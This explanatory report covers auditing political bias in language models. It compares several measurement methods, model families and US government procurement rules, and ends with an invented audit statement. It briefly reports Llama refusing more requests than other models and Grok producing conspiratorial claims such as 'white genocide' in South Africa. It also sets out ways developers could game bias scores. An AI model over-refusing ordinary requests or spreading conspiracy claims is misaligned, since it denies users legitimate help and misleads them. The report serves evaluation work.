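An auditor can check a measure by running it on text whose politics are already known. Rozado ran four methods on his deliberately slanted models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT. The three methods based on policy recommendations, remarks about public figures and quiz answers mostly placed the models on the intended side. The fourth, a phrase count, worked less well on RightwingGPT.

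An auditor who cannot train a model can tell an ordinary one to argue for a side, as Stray and colleagues did. In their survey, each side scored its own case higher than the other side did, by 0.26 for the conservative case and 0.28 for the liberal case. The approval measure therefore reacts about equally to a lean in either direction. But a model told to argue for one side is easy to detect, so the auditor should also replace 10 per cent of a set of balanced answers with one-sided ones, then 20 per cent, and check whether the score changes with the proportion.

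Testing a measure on non-political questions gives a baseline for its score when there is no political slant to find. For example, a grader that compares responses to paired prompts can be given a speech for cats as pets and a speech for dogs. If it fails 4 per cent of such pairs and 6 per cent of political ones, most of the political failures may be ordinary unevenness rather than political slant. Links in answers about recipes or phone repairs give a similar baseline for a citation score.

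The auditor can also swap the party names in an answer and grade it again. A fair grader's score should change sign and keep its size. Suppose an answer scores −0.3, leaning Democratic, and the swapped copy scores +0.1. Half the difference, −0.2, is the part of the original score that depends on the party names, and the average, −0.1, is the grader's own lean. The answer has to be about invented politicians or bills, because a swap that makes Ronald Reagan a Democrat makes the text false.

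Rozado measured the tone of what models wrote about 290 real people, so nobody can check the measure this way. Conversational models wrote more warmly about left-of-centre figures, but some of that difference could reflect what the individuals had done.

A second grading model, preferably from another company, can reveal errors that the first one makes consistently. When Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores for six models with GPT-5's, the correlation was 0.82 for refusals and 0.76 for acknowledging the other side. Rozado used GPT-4o mini to label the policy recommendations and the tone of the remarks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo to sort the quiz answers. Three of his four methods therefore depend on OpenAI models, and if those models share a political lean, that lean alone could make the three results agree.

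### Rozado's combined score

Rozado combined his four methods into one ranking. The methods measure different things on different scales, so he first converted each model's result *x* on each method to a standard score:

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average result on that method and σ is the standard deviation of the results. He then averaged each model's four standard scores with equal weight.

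Standardizing the scores puts the zero point at the average of the models tested. If three models score −2, −4 and −6 on a scale where negative numbers mean left, their standard scores are about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. The first model has a positive standard score although it leans left, and adding a fourth model would change the other three scores. Standard scores can rank models, but an auditor needs the original scores to judge whether any model is neutral.

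Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B ranked as the least biased of the 20 conversational models, followed by xAI's Grok Beta. Google also made the two that ranked as most biased, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, so a buyer can't infer much about a model's bias from its developer. According to Rozado, even the least biased models leaned moderately left, and a different mix of methods might have produced a different ranking.

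The methods disagreed about base models, which developers train only to continue text. These models scored close to the political centre on the quizzes but leaned mildly left on the other three methods. Rozado suggests that base models often answer quiz questions incoherently, even though he gave them examples to follow. Random answers can produce a moderate score, so the centrist result may show only that the models could not answer the quizzes coherently. Incoherence may also have weakened the lean that the other methods measured, and the models' true lean remains uncertain.

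The same problem may affect the top of the ranking. Four of the five conversational models with the least measured bias had roughly seven billion parameters or fewer, and models that small may give noisier answers. But Gemma 1.1 7B ranked 16th, so size alone does not explain the ranking.

An average also hides how the assistant a buyer chooses will behave. An assistant that scores −1.5 on wording, +1.5 on policy recommendations and 0 on the other two methods has the same average as one that scores 0 on all four, but it may use Democratic vocabulary to recommend Republican policies. Standardising can also magnify trivial differences, because it gives a method on which all the models nearly tie as much weight as one on which they differ widely.

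The four methods are also not fully independent. Rozado counted phrases in policy recommendations and remarks about public figures, then had a model label the same texts, so an unusual batch of texts could affect three results at once. An auditor should publish the separate results first and treat any combined score as a summary of them.

### The same model families under three methods

The table compares five model families across Rozado's ranking, Anthropic's paired prompts and the Berkeley approval survey. The studies tested different versions of the models, except that Anthropic and the Berkeley researchers both tested Llama Maverick. The last two columns come from the Berkeley survey.

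| Family | Rozado's rank, least biased first | Even-handedness on paired prompts | Liberal side's approval minus conservative side's | Issues on the approval frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 2nd of 20 (Grok Beta) | 96% (Grok 4) | 0.01 (Grok 4.1) | 5% |
| Claude | 6th (3.5 Sonnet) | 95% (Opus 4.1) | 0.06 (Opus 4.6) | 65% |
| Llama | 14th (Llama 3 70B) | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) | 0.10 (Llama Maverick) | 50% |
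| GPT | 17th (GPT-4o) | 89% (GPT-5) | 0.12 (GPT-5.4) | 75% |
| Gemini | 19th (1.5 Pro) | 97% (2.5 Pro) | 0.07 (3 Flash) | 35% |

Grok does well on every measure of symmetry but worst on the frontier. On 19 of the 20 issues, another answer in the survey did at least as well with both sides and better with one. Symmetry tests can't detect this, because an assistant can pass them by serving both sides equally badly. Grok's average gap was also small partly because its liberal leans on some issues cancelled out its conservative leans on others. Anthropic tested Grok 4 with reasoning on, while the Berkeley researchers used a version of Grok 4.1 without reasoning. A buyer could conclude that Grok helps both sides about equally on request, but not that its default answers are good or balanced on a given issue.

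GPT shows the opposite pattern. Its default answers were on the frontier for 75 per cent of issues, more than any other model's, but they also had the largest gap in approval. Being on the frontier is evidence of an answer's quality but not of its neutrality, because an answer can get there by pleasing one side a great deal. The deliberately conservative answers were on the frontier for 85 per cent of issues.

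Llama did badly on both paired prompts and equal approval, but the two results are not evidence of the same fault. The approval gap shows that liberals liked its default answers more than conservatives did. The paired-prompts score of 66 per cent shows that the two replies in a pair often differed in quality, but not which side got the worse one. Some failures may have been refusals, since Llama refused more requests than the other models. An auditor would have to count the failures by side before treating them as evidence of a liberal lean.

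Gemini ranked 19th of 20 in Rozado's ranking but first on paired prompts. Google may have changed the model between versions 1.5 and 2.5, or the methods may score different behaviour highly, and only running both methods on the same version would distinguish these explanations. Across the five families, models with higher paired-prompt scores tended to have smaller approval gaps, with a correlation of about −0.5, but with five models a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

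### How to score well without being neutral

A developer who knows the measure can improve the score without reducing the slant. Suppose an answer gives four reasons for keeping the estate tax and one for abolishing it, uses the phrase "estate tax" six times, and links to three left-leaning sites.

An answer that gives four reasons for the estate tax and one against could be edited to score as more neutral without changing those reasons. Replacing "estate tax" with "the federal levy on large inheritances" removes the partisan phrase and may leave a phrase count with nothing to score. Adding three links to right-leaning outlets at the bottom brings the average citation score close to zero, even if no sentence relies on them. Ending with a line that begins "However, others see the matter differently" could earn credit from Anthropic's grader for acknowledging opposing views.

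Approval is harder to fake with such edits, because readers who dislike an answer can object to boilerplate, as some did in the Berkeley survey. Faking it becomes easier if a model replaces the readers. Stray and colleagues propose automating their benchmark with synthetic respondents, checked against the real survey. That would make testing much cheaper, but a developer who trained an assistant against those respondents could end up exploiting their mistakes, and the auditor would need fresh human ratings to notice.

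Using several measures makes an audit harder to game only if each measure has to be gamed in a different way. Auditors can also publish half of the questions, so that outsiders can repeat the test, and keep the other half secret until the next audit. If a new version of the assistant improves only on the published half, the developer has probably trained for the test.

### What the US government requires

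These weaknesses matter to companies that sell language models to the US government, because they may have to show that their models are neutral. The requirement comes from Executive Order 14319 of 23 July 2025, published in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells agencies to buy only models developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

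- Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: models must be nonpartisan, with no intentional, hidden partisan judgments, and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

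The only dogma the order names is DEI, which American conservatives oppose, and all its examples are of AI models that went too far in that direction. An auditor who built a test from those examples would look for slant on only one side. OMB left out the words "such as DEI" when it restated the principle in its December 2025 memo.

The order also lets vendors meet its demand for transparency about ideological judgments by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. This part of the rule may allow a lean that users can readily see, which is closer to labelling slant than to removing it. But the order also demands a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool, and it does not specify how to reconcile the two demands.

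OMB's memo requires agencies to ask for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, resources for users, and a way for users to report violations. None of these has to include a political test. If an agency thinks the planned use requires more, it can ask for the system prompt, the results and methods of bias evaluations, scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions, and features that make a model cite its sources. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

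Under the Department of Energy's standard contract clause of May 2026, a system is neutral if by default it "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must run documented tests, including paired prompts where feasible, on test sets that the government defines or approves, and verify compliance again each year. The clause comes closer to an operational definition than the other documents do, but it sets no pass mark. Read literally, "viewpoint" could cover the belief that vaccines cause autism, which a truth-seeking model has to disfavour.

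The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, moved the other way. In August, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three allied organisations had urged it to remove the "unbiased AI" requirements from its draft, arguing that they were ill-defined. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause mostly dropped the term, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. But the government may run automated assessments for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a model at any time.

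The critics were only partly relieved. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who objects that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. GSA can still ask for testing methods tied to the principles that its clause no longer lists. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

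Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on 20 October the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and gave them contract templates to adapt to each purchase. A vendor could therefore face different wording from the Pentagon, GSA and the Department of Energy for the same model. Contracts that predate OMB's memo may escape the requirements for a while, because until those contracts are extended, agencies have to amend them only "to the extent practicable". Hickok calls this a massive loophole and notes that xAI signed an 18-month contract for Grok in September 2025.

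### Which measures count as evidence

The measures used in an audit match some of these requirements better than others.

| Requirement | Useful evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers that admit uncertainty | Fact checks against sources named in advance | Disputes over which sources to trust |
| Neutral default behaviour | Balance grades and approval scores for default answers to open questions | How large a lean breaks the rule |
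| Equal service to both sides | Paired prompts, with a quality mark for each reply | Answers to people who have not asked for one side |
| No unsolicited ideological content | Politically empty questions | What counts as ideological |
| No intentionally encoded judgments | System prompts and training records | Intentions that nobody wrote down |

OMB names paired prompts as an example of a bias evaluation, so vendors are likely to offer them, but they are weak evidence on their own. Hickok's organisation belonged to a coalition that warned OMB about Grok's conspiratorial output, including claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Grok 4 could still score 96 per cent on Anthropic's pairs, because a high average over fixed requests can hide rare failures and does not cover subjects outside the test.

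To check for unsolicited political content, an agency could ask the assistant for help with 200 ordinary tasks, such as summarising a maintenance log, and count the political remarks in its answers. If there are none, the true rate for tasks of that kind is probably below 1.5 per cent (roughly three divided by the number of answers). Phrase counts and citation scores are more useful for comparing versions of an assistant. GSA requires contractors to report within seven days a change that materially increases bias. Rerunning the same questions on the new version could show which answers to examine more closely.

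### A model audit statement

The following audit is invented. The middle column gives a result the evidence supports, and the right column shows how a press release might describe it.

| Part | Supported statement | Overclaiming version |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | On disputes about values, the assistant's default answers give each side's main reasons similar space and care. | "Assistant X is objective." |
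| Zero point | One-sided answers favour left and right equally often, and opposing sides approve equally. | "It sits in the political centre." |
| Questions | 120 open questions from real users, one on each of 120 US topics that the auditors fixed in advance. | "We tested every major issue." |
| Settings | Version 3.2 in the public app, 2–6 November 2026, in English, with a new account, no memory or web search, and one reply per question. | Not stated |
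| Method | A Democrat and a Republican graded every answer without knowing which product wrote it. In a survey, each side gave 1,800 ratings, spread over 20 of the answers. | "Experts confirmed the results." |
| Result | Ten answers favoured the left and seven the right, a lean of 2.5 percentage points to the left. Approval was 0.66 on the liberal side and 0.64 on the conservative side. | "It is 97.5 per cent unbiased." |
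| Error | The 95 per cent margin is 6.7 points for the lean and 0.02 for the approval gap. The auditors had set limits of 10 points and 0.05, and both results stay inside them. | Not stated |
| Checks | When told to take a side, the assistant got the expected grade on 113 left-wing and 110 right-wing answers out of 120. The graders' kappa was 0.70. | "Our method is proven." |
| Limits | The audit did not cover factual accuracy, charged prompts, long conversations, other languages or later versions. The approval margin applies only to the 20 answers surveyed. | "People of any politics can trust its answers." |

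The press release gets 97.5 per cent by subtracting the lean from 100, although 17 of the 120 answers, or 14 per cent, favoured one side. The supported statement gives a range for the true lean, from about 4 points to the right to 9 points to the left, so a buyer with a stricter limit of 5 points in either direction can see that this audit is too small to show that the assistant qualifies.
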